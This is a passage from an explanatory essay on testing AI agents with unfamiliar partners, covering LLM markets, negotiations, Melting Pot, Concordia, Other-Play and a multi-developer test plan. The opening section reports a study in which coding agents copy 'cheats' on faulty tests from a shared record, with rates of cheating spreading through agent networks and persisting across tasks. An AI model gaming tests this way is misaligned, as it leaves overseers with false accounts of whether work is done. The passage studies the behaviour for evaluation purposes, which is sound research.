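0.09 × 0.86 + 0.91 × 0.09 ≈ 0.16

If the first agent is GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheats 44% of the time, the probability is

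0.44 × 0.86 + 0.56 × 0.09 ≈ 0.43

This assumes that GPT-4.1 copies a Luna agent's cheat as readily as it copied the planted cheats in the experiment. That is plausible, because Vaid took the planted cheats in several experiments from a real Luna agent and may have used the same ones with the other models. No experiment tested the assumption in a live mixed team.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the record contained an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is stronger evidence than finding no cheating among honest copies, because these agents could see an example of cheating. But the result may not apply to other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

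Seeing a cheat made agents more likely to cheat, even when no authority had approved it. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the Luna agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In networks of 256 Luna agents, where the record didn't show whether cheats were accepted or rejected, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. After three rounds, 12% of agents cheated in networks with warnings and 30% in networks without them.

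Vaid also tested whether the effect lasted. Luna agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. The weights were the same throughout, so the effect depended mostly on what was still in the agent's conversation. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, so even widespread cheating did not always carry over to the next task.

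## Language models in markets and negotiations

The coding agents in Vaid's experiments influenced one another through a shared record, but traders in a market can do so through the price alone, without knowing who the others are. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when language models make the forecasts that set a price.

### Six forecasters and one price

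The researchers repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment with language models in place of people. An asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and money in the bank earns 5% interest. In each of 50 periods, six agents forecast the asset's price one period ahead. Higher forecasts increase demand, so the forecasts themselves determine the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset's fundamental value, based on its dividends alone, is 60, because 3 is 5% of 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60, and the forecasts come true. If two agents forecast 1000, the highest number allowed, and four forecast 60, the average forecast is about 373 and the price is about 358.

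Each agent is told the dividend, the interest rate, past prices and its own earlier forecasts, but not the formula, the number of other agents or their forecasts. An agent earns 1300 for a perfect forecast and nothing if it is off by 7 or more, so it does best by predicting the others' forecasts.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, first in markets of six copies of the same model, with 6 to 20 runs per model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Four models (o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B) produced a bubble in every run, ten never did, and Qwen3-32B did in 40% of its runs. In the original experiment, five of the six groups of people produced a bubble.

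Slightly optimistic copies can easily keep a bubble going. Six copies can hold the price at 300 if each forecasts only 312. If four of the six agents forecast 60 instead, the other two must each forecast 816 to keep it there.

### A market of six different models

The researchers then ran 50 mixed markets, each with one agent from Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think, R1-Llama, Gemma, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had produced bubbles in markets made up of their own copies. Averaging the results of the six copy tests predicts bubbles in a third of runs, but 26 of the 50 mixed markets had one.

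The copy tests were even more misleading about how much the runs would vary. The mixed-market runs differed only in their random seeds, yet 15 stayed close to 60 throughout, 9 fluctuated without a bubble, and 6 were fairly calm for 25 periods, with a bubble forming later. In the copy tests, 14 of the 15 models had given the same result every time, so a tester might have thought that a single run of the mixed market was enough.

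The bubbles also show that some models changed their behavior. Among copies, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had forecast 60 or close to it. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen above about 657, even if the other four agents had all forecast 1000, but actual prices went well beyond that.

The researchers tried only this one market of six different models. When they put five Qwen3-14B agents together with one agent running another model, a bubble formed in every run, so some mixtures are as predictable as groups of copies.

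### How two models adapted to trend followers

In the markets with five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, then followed the price trend when 60 turned out to be wrong. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, blending the fundamental value with the trend before relying on the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to reason about what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that.

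The table shows average earnings per period and the shape of the first bubble:

| Market | Earnings of the sixth agent | Earnings of each Qwen agent | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Five Qwen3-14B, one GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

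Gemini-3-Flash earned more than the Qwen agents and made the bubbles rise and burst faster, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than the Qwen agents and made the bubbles rise more slowly. Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash increased the market's volatility and GPT-5 Mini reduced it. Testing each model against copies of itself would have shown almost no difference between the two, because both forecast at or near 60 among copies and the price stayed there.

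Some of Gemini-3-Flash's advantage may come from memory. It sometimes cited the price formula, which was not in its instructions, and it could identify the 2008 experiment when asked. GPT-5 Mini could identify the experiment too, but its explanations showed no sign that it used this knowledge. In a market that no one has written about, the gap between the two models might be smaller.

### Why an even split between copies says little

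Bargaining raises a different problem for copy tests. Suppose a seller will accept no less than 40 for an item and a buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price in between gives them a total gain of 60 to divide. At 70, each gains 30, and at 90, the seller gains 50 and the buyer 10.

When a model bargains with a copy of itself, its share of the gain averages exactly 50% over both roles, just as win rates do in a contest between copies. This is true whether it bargains well or badly, so two weak negotiators can split the gain as evenly as two tough ones.

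*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading these splits can be. Five models haggled over products listed on Craigslist and Amazon, with each model playing both buyer and seller against every model, including a copy of itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 listings, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Each side's price limit was private, and a negotiation could last up to ten rounds.

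The next table shows the average share of the gain that two of the models won in completed deals. The shares against the other four models are calculated from the published averages.

| Model | As buyer, against a copy | As buyer, against the other four | As seller, against a copy | As seller, against the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 32% | 51% | 68% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 32% | 52% | 49% |

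Against the other models, o3 was a much better buyer than DeepSeek-V3. Someone choosing a buyer from the copy tests would have picked DeepSeek-V3, which won 49% to o3's 32%. The o3 buyer did badly against its copy because o3 is also the toughest seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price quickly enough to close most deals.

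### Bad deals that one buyer brings out

In 200 of the 600 listings, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side, and both should have walked away. GPT-4.1, as the seller, accepted a losing deal in 11.5% of these negotiations when the buyer was o3. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%.

Both models' averages over the five buyers, 2.3% and 1.9%, are exactly what they would be if each had accepted losing deals only from o3. A test with copies would therefore have found no losing deals in 200 attempts, although each model accepted about 20 when o3, a more persistent buyer, pushed it. A seller's copy is a poor test of its firmness if the copy does not push hard as a buyer. o3 accepted no losing deals when it sold to its own copy, so it resisted the same buyer that had succeeded against the other two models.

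Developers use copies to check for this kind of mistake. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) selected models for a negotiation benchmark partly through six games in which each model negotiated with its copy over a piece of land. No deal was possible because the buyer insisted on full freedom to use the site and the seller insisted on preserving its current use. Only models that walked away in all six games advanced to the next stage. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are in the final set of 13 models, so they presumably passed the screen, but it did not test them against a buyer like o3.

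### Total gains with a copy and shares against others

*PieArena* uses scenarios from business school courses. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds and keep their priorities private. In the *mirror* games, each model negotiated a job offer with a copy of itself 20 times. The offer has several parts, such as salary, start date and location, so both sides can gain by conceding what matters less to them. The score was the pair's total gain as a percentage of the highest possible total, which is a better measure for copies than how they divide the gain.

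For cross-play, Zhu and colleagues used three other scenarios:

- a similar job offer;
- a license for an invention, with an upfront payment and a bonus if regulators approve it;
- a contractor's price for a home repair or similar job.

Each pair of models met 12 times in each scenario, six times in each assignment of roles. The researchers then estimated each model's skill from the shares of the gain that it won, using a formula that also adjusts for the scenario and for who speaks first:

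log-odds of A's expected share = skill of A − skill of B + advantage of A's role + effect of speaking first

The table compares the rankings of six of the 13 models, where 1 is best:

| Model | Total gain with a copy | All cross-play | Cross-play, job offer | Cross-play, contractor's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 5 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
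| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Across all 13 models, the mirror ranking and the overall cross-play ranking have a Spearman correlation of about 0.45. GPT-5 ranked first in both, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked last against its own copy and fourth in cross-play. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80% of the possible total in their job negotiations, compared with 87% for pairs of business students. Yet Claude Opus 4.5 won the largest shares against other models in a similar job-offer negotiation, which suggests that an agent can be good at claiming value even if it is poor at creating it.

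The disagreement has causes other than the change of partner. Mirror and cross-play games differed in their scenarios and in what was measured, and many of the skill estimates are too close together to rank reliably. Even the two cross-play rankings, for the job offer and the contractor's price, are practically unrelated (correlation about −0.10). Changing the task therefore altered the rankings at least as much as replacing copies with other models did.

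The mirror and cross-play rankings agreed better, with a correlation of about 0.79, when the researchers had every model prepare before each message. The model wrote private notes about the other side's offers and priorities, then planned its next move. With this preparation, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 80% to 90% of the possible total, and no model did significantly worse than the students. The preparation may have improved the agreement between rankings by removing failures to track several issues at once, which had lowered some models' scores more in the mirror games than in cross-play.

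Success against other models did not fully carry over to people either. With the extra help, GPT-5 ranked first in both the job offer and contractor's price negotiations. Against business students, it won 62% of the gain when negotiating a property's price. In the job offer it won 46%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. The students had just received specific training for that kind of negotiation.

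### What happens when agents learn more about each other

The remaining use of copies as a proxy is to predict the effect of a rule change. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Who Should Know What?* by changing how much agents knew about each other's preferences, first among copies of ten models and then in mixed pairs.

In the trading game, each of two agents has plenty of a good that the other values more. Under the *coarse* rule, agents know only which good the other prefers. Under the *full* rule, they also know exactly how much each good is worth to the other.

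Knowing the other side's exact values can lead a trader to make an offer that reduces the total gain. Suppose Ann has two apples, each worth 45 to her and 95 to Bob. Bob has two pears, each worth 55 to Ann and 5 to him. If they swap everything, Ann gains 20 and Bob gains 180, for a total of 200. If Ann offers only one apple for both pears, she gains 65 and Bob gains 85, but the total falls to 150. Ann is more likely to make this offer if she knows how little Bob values his pears.

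When agents traded with copies of themselves, the effect of having exact values depended on the model. GPT-5.1 agents' total gains fell from 97.2% to 88.4% of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5 agents' gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. Weaker traders could use the information to find better deals, but agents that already found good deals mostly used it to demand more.

Erdogan and colleagues also tested bargaining over a single item and auctions. In bargaining, the score is 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. If one side gets a fraction s of the gain, the score is

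4s(1 − s)

A 90–10 split, for example, scores 0.36. Under the coarse rule, the agents know only whether a profitable price exists, while under the full rule they know each other's price limits.

In the auctions, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A matched pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. If an item costs a seller 20 and is worth 80 to a buyer, a trade would give them a combined gain of 60, but they lose that gain if the seller asks for 60 and the buyer offers 40. When agents knew everyone's exact costs and values, sellers asked for more with every model tested, and buyers offered less with nearly every model. Total gains fell for nine of the ten models. For Claude Opus 5.5, they fell from 94.6% to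 64.1% of the maximum.

For the mixed pairs, the researchers used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3. In auctions, one model played all the buyers and the other all the sellers, and the results average both assignments. The table shows how many percentage points the score changed when agents received full instead of coarse information. The figures for trade and bargaining are averages over three types of market.

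| Pair | Trade | Bargaining | Auctions with large possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.4 | +6.1 | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | −6.3 | +7.7 | −17.9 |
| GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3 | −0.4 | −5.2 | −16.5 |
| Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +2.4 | +30.3 | −15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | +5.1 | +32.0 | −5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 | +17.8 | +36.9 | −10.2 |

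### Where the effect kept its sign and where it reversed

The copy tests predicted the effect on trade fairly well. Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 had each gained from full information when tested among copies, and they also gained in all three types of market when paired with each other. With full information, copies of GPT-5.1 had lost 8.8 points and copies of Claude Sonnet 5 had gained 13.5. The average of these changes is about +2.4, the same as the actual effect when the two models were paired, though one such match could be a coincidence.

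In bargaining, full information helped copies of Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.3, and every mixed pair of these three models. Copies of GPT-5.1 scored 20 points lower with full information, but GPT-5.1's pairs with Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher on average. All three mixed pairs that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full information when the possible gain was large, as its copies had, but better when the gain was small. This was probably because knowing the exact limits helped the agents find the narrow range of acceptable prices when the gain was small.

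The auctions had the clearest reversal. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model whose copies gained from full information, yet every mixed pair that included it lost overall. Its pair with Claude Sonnet 5 lost at least 4.9 points. Copies of Claude Sonnet 5 had lost only 1.6 points, so the average of the two copy tests predicts a loss of less than one point or even a gain for the mixed pair.

The likely reason is that Gemini 3.7 Flash was also the only model whose buyers did not lower their offers when given full information. In the copy test, its sellers asked for more, but its own buyers still offered enough for most trades to go through. When the same sellers met another model's buyers, they still asked for more, but the buyers offered less.

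When the possible gains were large, however, the copy tests correctly predicted the direction of full information's effect. Full information reduced gains among copies of nine of the ten models, left them unchanged for Claude Sonnet 5, and reduced them in all six mixed pairs. Anyone using the copy tests to decide whether to reveal exact values in such an auction would have made the right choice. The size of the loss is less certain, particularly for Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which lost the most among copies but were not tested in any mixed pair.

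Changing the task can also reverse the effect of full information, even among copies. Full information reduced the gains of GPT-5.1 agents when they traded two kinds of goods, but when they traded ten kinds, it raised their gains from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum, because good trades were harder to find without exact values.

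## Tests with partners other than copies

The mixed auctions and negotiations exposed problems that tests against copies had missed, but they required many runs and access to several developers' models. Tests with partners that are easier to obtain and run can expose some of the same problems.

### Six kinds of partner

The table starts with the partner that is usually cheapest and ends with the most demanding.

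| Partner | What the tester needs | What the test can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with a different prompt | A few alternative prompts | Trouble with partners that have other goals | Habits that come from the shared weights |
| An agent from another seed | Another training run | Conventions that the agent settled on by chance | Habits that the training method produces every time |
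| A scripted partner | A program for each behavior | The agent's response to a specific behavior, such as constant defection | Behavior that nobody thought to script |
| An agent from another training method | A second method and more training | Habits that one method produces every time | Habits common to everything one laboratory builds |
| A rival's model | Paid access | Results with a partner the agent may really meet | Unreleased versions, and the prompts and tools that the rival's customers add |
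| A person | Recruitment and pay | How people respond and adapt to the agent | Rare failures, since each person plays only a few games |

Changing a prompt is easy, but a tester has to guess which prompts will make a copy act like a future partner. Guo and colleagues' selfish copies of GPT-6 Luna have this limitation.

Developers can afford to train a card-playing agent again from a different random seed, but hardly any would train a second large language model just to give the first one a partner. An older or smaller model from the same developer is a cheaper substitute, though it probably behaves in many of the same ways as the new model.

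Scripts make it easy to repeat a precise challenge, but most do not adapt to the agent. In a competitive game, a tester can instead train an opponent to look for the agent's weaknesses, as Wang and colleagues did against KataGo.

It makes sense to start with partners that are easy to obtain. Hu and colleagues argue that agents that fail with partners trained by the same method from different seeds are unlikely to succeed with agents from a different method, let alone with people. There are exceptions, such as the Hanabi agent that did far better with the rule-based program it had trained with than with its own copy. Success with an easily obtained partner is weaker evidence than failure. Canaan and colleagues' Rainbow agents did well with partners trained from other seeds but badly with rule-based programs.

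### Melting Pot: testing agents as a majority and as a minority

DeepMind's Melting Pot is a large collection of tests with unfamiliar partners. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) explains the need for it with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company cannot know in advance whether its cars will be the majority or a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars. The share may also change from day to day, for instance if a competitor recalls its cars.

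Each test combines a game with *background agents* that the agents under test have never met. Researchers may train their agents in the game for as long as they like, but never with the background agents. There are three modes:

- In *resident* mode, the agents under test are the majority.
- In *visitor* mode, they are the minority.
- In *universalization* mode, copies of a single agent fill every seat, so this is a copy test.

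The main score is the average reward of the agents under test, leaving out the background agents.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger version with more than 50 games and 250 tests. In one game, sixteen players plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favorite color and 1 point for any other. The more berries of one color there are, the faster that color ripens, so the group does best if it plants mostly one color. In one visitor test, four agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green, and have to go along with that choice. In a resident test, two newcomers that plant red or green join fourteen agents under test.

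Researchers train background agents with rewards chosen to encourage a particular behavior. Simple code can then combine several behaviors. In a river-cleaning game, for example, one background agent cleans only if others do.

### How unfamiliar partners changed the results

Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three methods in 21 games. In most games, they also used a *prosocial* version of each method, in which each agent learned to maximize the group's average reward.

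In two coordination games, the prosocial versions of two methods scored about as well with their training partners as the ordinary versions did. With background agents, the prosocial versions scored closer to random play. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

This result favors the ordinary agents, but the background agents earned more on average alongside the prosocial ones. A developer that cares how its agents affect others should therefore also record the partners' rewards.

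In a game about chemical reactions, agents trained with OPRE did well with their training partners and with background agents, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some had specialized in one part of the job and relied on others to do the rest.

A test with unfamiliar partners can still be a poor one. In one cooking test in Melting Pot 2.0, an agent that acted at random outscored every trained agent, because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks while the trained agents interfered with them.

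Hiding the partners is not enough if teams know the games and can do well in them without cooperating. A contest based on Melting Pot had this weakness. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, analyzed the entries from its 23 teams, which the organizers had run on 51 tests that the teams had not seen. The winning entry used hand-written rules for specific games. The top entries were more likely than others to score well when a test required no cooperative abilities, while some lower-scoring entries were better at particular kinds of cooperation.

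### The Concordia contest for language-model agents

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar contest for language-model agents, held in late 2024. Its five settings included haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, and the teams wrote only the surrounding software, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation.

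In the first phase, agents from 25 teams and a baseline agent played in 14 scenarios the teams had not seen, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as the minority. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best, the agents averaged 0.426. Only five did significantly better than the baseline. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so they may have tailored the agents too closely to those scenarios.

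The five agents with the highest ratings and the baseline then played one another. The ratings use the Elo system, which estimates skill from wins and losses, as in chess:

| Agent | Rank in first phase | Rating in first phase | Rating in final | Place in final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1 | 1588 | 1433 | 6 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 2 | 1577 | 1538 | 2 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 1476 | 4 |
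| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1561 | 1 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1562 | 1533 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 1459 | 5 |

The first-phase leader came last, behind the baseline, and the fourth-ranked agent won. Some reshuffling was likely in any case, because the top five were nearly tied. If one agent's rating is d points higher than another's, it should do better in this share of comparisons:

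1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 26-point gap between first and fifth place implied that the leader would do better in only 54% of comparisons. The leader's fall below the baseline is more surprising, because its 111-point lead over the baseline implied that it would do better in 65% of comparisons. Still, this was a single final with six agents.

The agents all had the same weights but ran in different software, so the contest did not test rivals' models against one another. The difference in software alone may have been enough to change the ranking. If customers will build their own agents on a developer's model, the developer could learn from testing copies that run in different software.

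### Practice with a relabeled partner

Developers can also use training to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play, which still trains an agent with itself but prevents the two sides from relying on arbitrary labels.

Ordinary self-play training looks for policies π₁ and π₂ that maximize J(π₁, π₂), the average score when the two play together. Other-Play maximizes

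the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabelings φ

A relabeling swaps choices that the rules treat alike, such as red and blue in Hanabi, and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the swap. In the lever game, an agent that always pulls the same one of the nine identical levers matches its relabeled partner only one time in nine, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever instead.

In every Other-Play practice game, each player sees Hanabi's five colors in its own random order, one of 120 possible. If an agent tries using a yellow hint to mean "discard your first card", its partner may see the hint as blue, so the code fails and the agent abandons it. Codes that treat all colors alike can survive. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which a stranger would be unlikely to guess.

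Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to two versions of the learning method SAD. In one version, the agent also learned to predict which cards were playable. The table shows average Hanabi scores:

| Training | With training partner | With other agents trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

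Other-Play greatly improved scores with unfamiliar partners and hardly changed scores with the training partner. The best Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with the 20 board game club members, compared with 9.15 for the self-play agent. When different people played the same deck with the two agents, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. The Other-Play agent still lost all three lives in 45% of its games.

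Other-Play assumes that the designer knows which choices are interchangeable. It also assumes that the partner's designer has prepared the partner to work with strangers, which is often false. Because Other-Play treats labels as meaningless, it cannot use shared associations that might help strangers coordinate, such as language models' preference for the letter A.

### Seeds as a stand-in for independent developers

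Other-Play should ideally work when different teams each write their own program for it. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents with different seeds are a fair substitute for agents from such teams. They trained eight agents with each of 22 versions of the method, which differed in details such as the type of neural network and how the learning rate changed over time. Eleven versions were good enough to keep.

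In Yokai, agents scored 4.89 with other seeds of the same version (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with agents from other versions (4.75 to 4.94). These scores are nearly equal, but the intervals are wide enough that there could still be a real gap of about 0.3 points.

The test covered only one coordination method and one game, and it used versions that a single team had written, excluding the weak ones. Independent teams might interpret the method differently or release an agent that coordinates badly. Competing developers of language models have not agreed on a coordination method at all, so seeds can't stand in for their models.

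### Practice with many partners in many places

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) presents Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), a method that prepares agents for unfamiliar partners by varying both partners and environments.

First, six agents learn separately by self-play in randomly generated Overcooked kitchens. The researchers save each agent at an early, middle and late stage of training, so the saved partners differ in skill as well as habits. A new agent then practices with these partners, which no longer learn, and tries to maximize

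the average of S(agent, partner, kitchen) over all partners and kitchens

where S is the team's score. The agent also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like after its next move. Because this depends partly on the partner's move, the agent has to learn to anticipate its partner. Agents trained without the prediction task did clearly worse with strangers.

The researchers first tried CECP in a simpler game, in which both agents must stand on the same one of two goals. They trained comparison agents by self-play with goals in many different places, as Jha and colleagues had done. These agents handled new goal positions well but new partners less well. When both the positions and the partners were new, the comparison agents scored about half as much as CECP agents. Varied maps had been enough in Jha and colleagues' own experiment with a similar game, so varied surroundings prevent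 private conventions only in some cases.

Next, 73 people played Overcooked with agents from six training methods in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The CECP agents had not trained in either one, but they scored significantly higher with people than any of the others. People also rated them as more adaptable. The comparison did not include E3T, whose agents had scored higher with people than Jha and colleagues' agents had.

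CECP agents also adjusted to their partner's skill. In one situation, an agent usually put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained. With a less trained partner, it preferred another pot that needed only one more onion, so that the team would finish at least one soup.

CECP relies on future partners resembling the practice partners and new places resembling the generated ones. Its practice partners were less varied than those of three other methods. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in a group act in the same situation, and CECP's group scored 0.299, while the other methods' groups scored between 0.309 and 0.429. A more varied group might prepare the agent better.

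### A test plan for five developers' models

Suppose a tester wants to know how models from five developers will behave together. Some tasks need two agents in different roles, such as buyer and seller, and others need five agents in similar seats. The following plan covers both:

| Part of the plan | Who takes part | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of copies | Each model with its copy | 5 |
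| Mixed pairs | Every two models, in both roles | 20 |
| Homogeneous teams | Five copies of one model | 5 |
| One-stranger groups | Four copies of one model and one agent of another | 20 |
| Sampled mixtures | Random draws from the other 101 compositions | 30 |

Each one-stranger group tests two models at once. A group with four copies of model A and one agent of model B shows how A behaves in the majority and how B behaves among copies of another model. If the five seats have different roles, the tester should rotate the models through them.

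The sampled mixtures should reflect how often the tester expects each group to occur, in line with *Emergence World*'s advice to test representative mixtures. Suppose that the models will make up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of deployed agents, and that agents meet at random. The chance that all five agents in a group run on the same model is then

0.4⁵ + 0.25⁵ + 0.15⁵ + 0.1⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 1.1%

One-stranger groups account for another 9.5% and all other mixtures for 89.4%. The expected result is therefore

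0.011 × (homogeneous average) + 0.095 × (one-stranger average) + 0.894 × (sampled average)

In the first two averages, the tester weights each group by how common they expect it to be. The sampled average needs no further weighting if the tester draws common mixtures more often.

In practice, agents do not meet at random. When a company runs a whole team on one model, groups of copies become more common, so the weights should be higher for such groups.

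Thirty draws can easily miss a rare but dangerous mixture. A mixture with a 1% chance of appearing in each draw has a 74% chance of being missed by all thirty. The tester should therefore pick a few extra mixtures by hand, such as ones that combine the models that had the worst results when tested in pairs, and report their results separately.

### How many runs to make

With 20 runs per combination, the plan takes 500 games between pairs and 1,100 between groups. This is enough to find only large effects. If an outcome occurs about half the time, 20 runs measure its rate to within about 22 percentage points, 100 runs to within 10 and 400 runs to within 5, at 95% confidence.

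Detecting rare failures takes more runs. If n runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Twenty runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a rate of 15%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

When the goal is an average over many mixtures, it is better to add mixtures than to repeat the same ones. If K randomly drawn mixtures each have n runs, the variance of their average is

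B/K + W/(Kn)

where B is the variance between mixtures and W is the variance between runs of the same mixture. For a fixed total of Kn runs, the second term stays the same and the first shrinks as K grows. Some repeats are still necessary, because a single mixture can produce very different outcomes, as Saxena and colleagues' market of six models did.

Starting every combination from the same conditions also removes some of the luck from comparisons. Hu and colleagues did this by giving both agents the same decks.

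### Results that share an agent

One model is a bad partner and affects 8 of the 20 results for mixed pairs, so these results are not independent evidence about how models in general work together.

The Hanabi results show how much one agent can affect an average. When Hu and colleagues left out the worst of their twelve agents trained with SAD and Other-Play, the average score for pairs of different agents rose from 15.32 to 18.28. These figures imply that the worst agent averaged about 0.5 points with the other eleven.

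A tester can check whether the conclusion depends on one model by leaving out each model in turn and recalculating the average. If it does, the tester should say so. Extra runs with the same five models cannot remove this dependence, but it matters only if the tester wants to draw conclusions about other models. Repeated runs of each pair give a valid margin of error for the five models themselves.

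### New versions of a model

When one developer replaces its model, 9 of the 25 results for pairs go out of date: one for the model with its copy and eight for the model paired with each of the other four in both roles. The same is true of 9 of the 25 results for homogeneous teams and one-stranger groups. A model with a 25% share would appear in about three quarters of randomly formed groups of five, since 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76.

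The tester should rerun these combinations, along with a few that do not include the new model. If the results for the combinations without the new model have changed too, something else is different, such as the test software or another developer's model.

Even a small change to an agent can alter a ranking. In the first version of Melting Pot, V-MPO was the best of three training methods, followed by OPRE and A3C. In Melting Pot 2.0, A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a component they had added to A3C to adjust for differences in the size of rewards. But they had also added it to OPRE, which still came last, and the tests had changed.

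### Who could test rivals' models together

Anyone who can pay for access can try this plan with released models if the developers' terms allow it, but it is harder to try with unreleased models.

In 2020, Jesse Clifton asked on the Alignment Forum how developers will train their systems to deal with systems from other labs. Raemon and Dakara list the question in *Multipolar Scenarios*, a page on the forum about futures in which no single AI takes over. Practice with copies is easier, since developers are likely to guard the code of powerful agents closely. Practice with a rival's unreleased agent would require the two developers to cooperate.

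In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Those tests mostly examined one model at a time, but a similar agreement could cover tests of mixed groups.

In a joint test, each developer could keep its weights and code private by running its own agent and exchanging only moves and messages through a server that a neutral organizer controls. Rivals might still learn something about an unreleased model from its moves, so the organizer could limit the number of games and share only the scores. An independent evaluator or government institute with early access to several developers' models could also run the whole test itself.

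Agents that continue to learn after release may get plenty of practice with rival developers' agents in everyday work, but they will get very little in rare, high-stakes encounters, where a mistake could do the most harm. Developers could simulate such encounters together and use them for training as well as testing. They would then need to keep some partners and scenarios out of training, because testing an agent with partners it has trained with doesn't measure how it behaves with unfamiliar ones.
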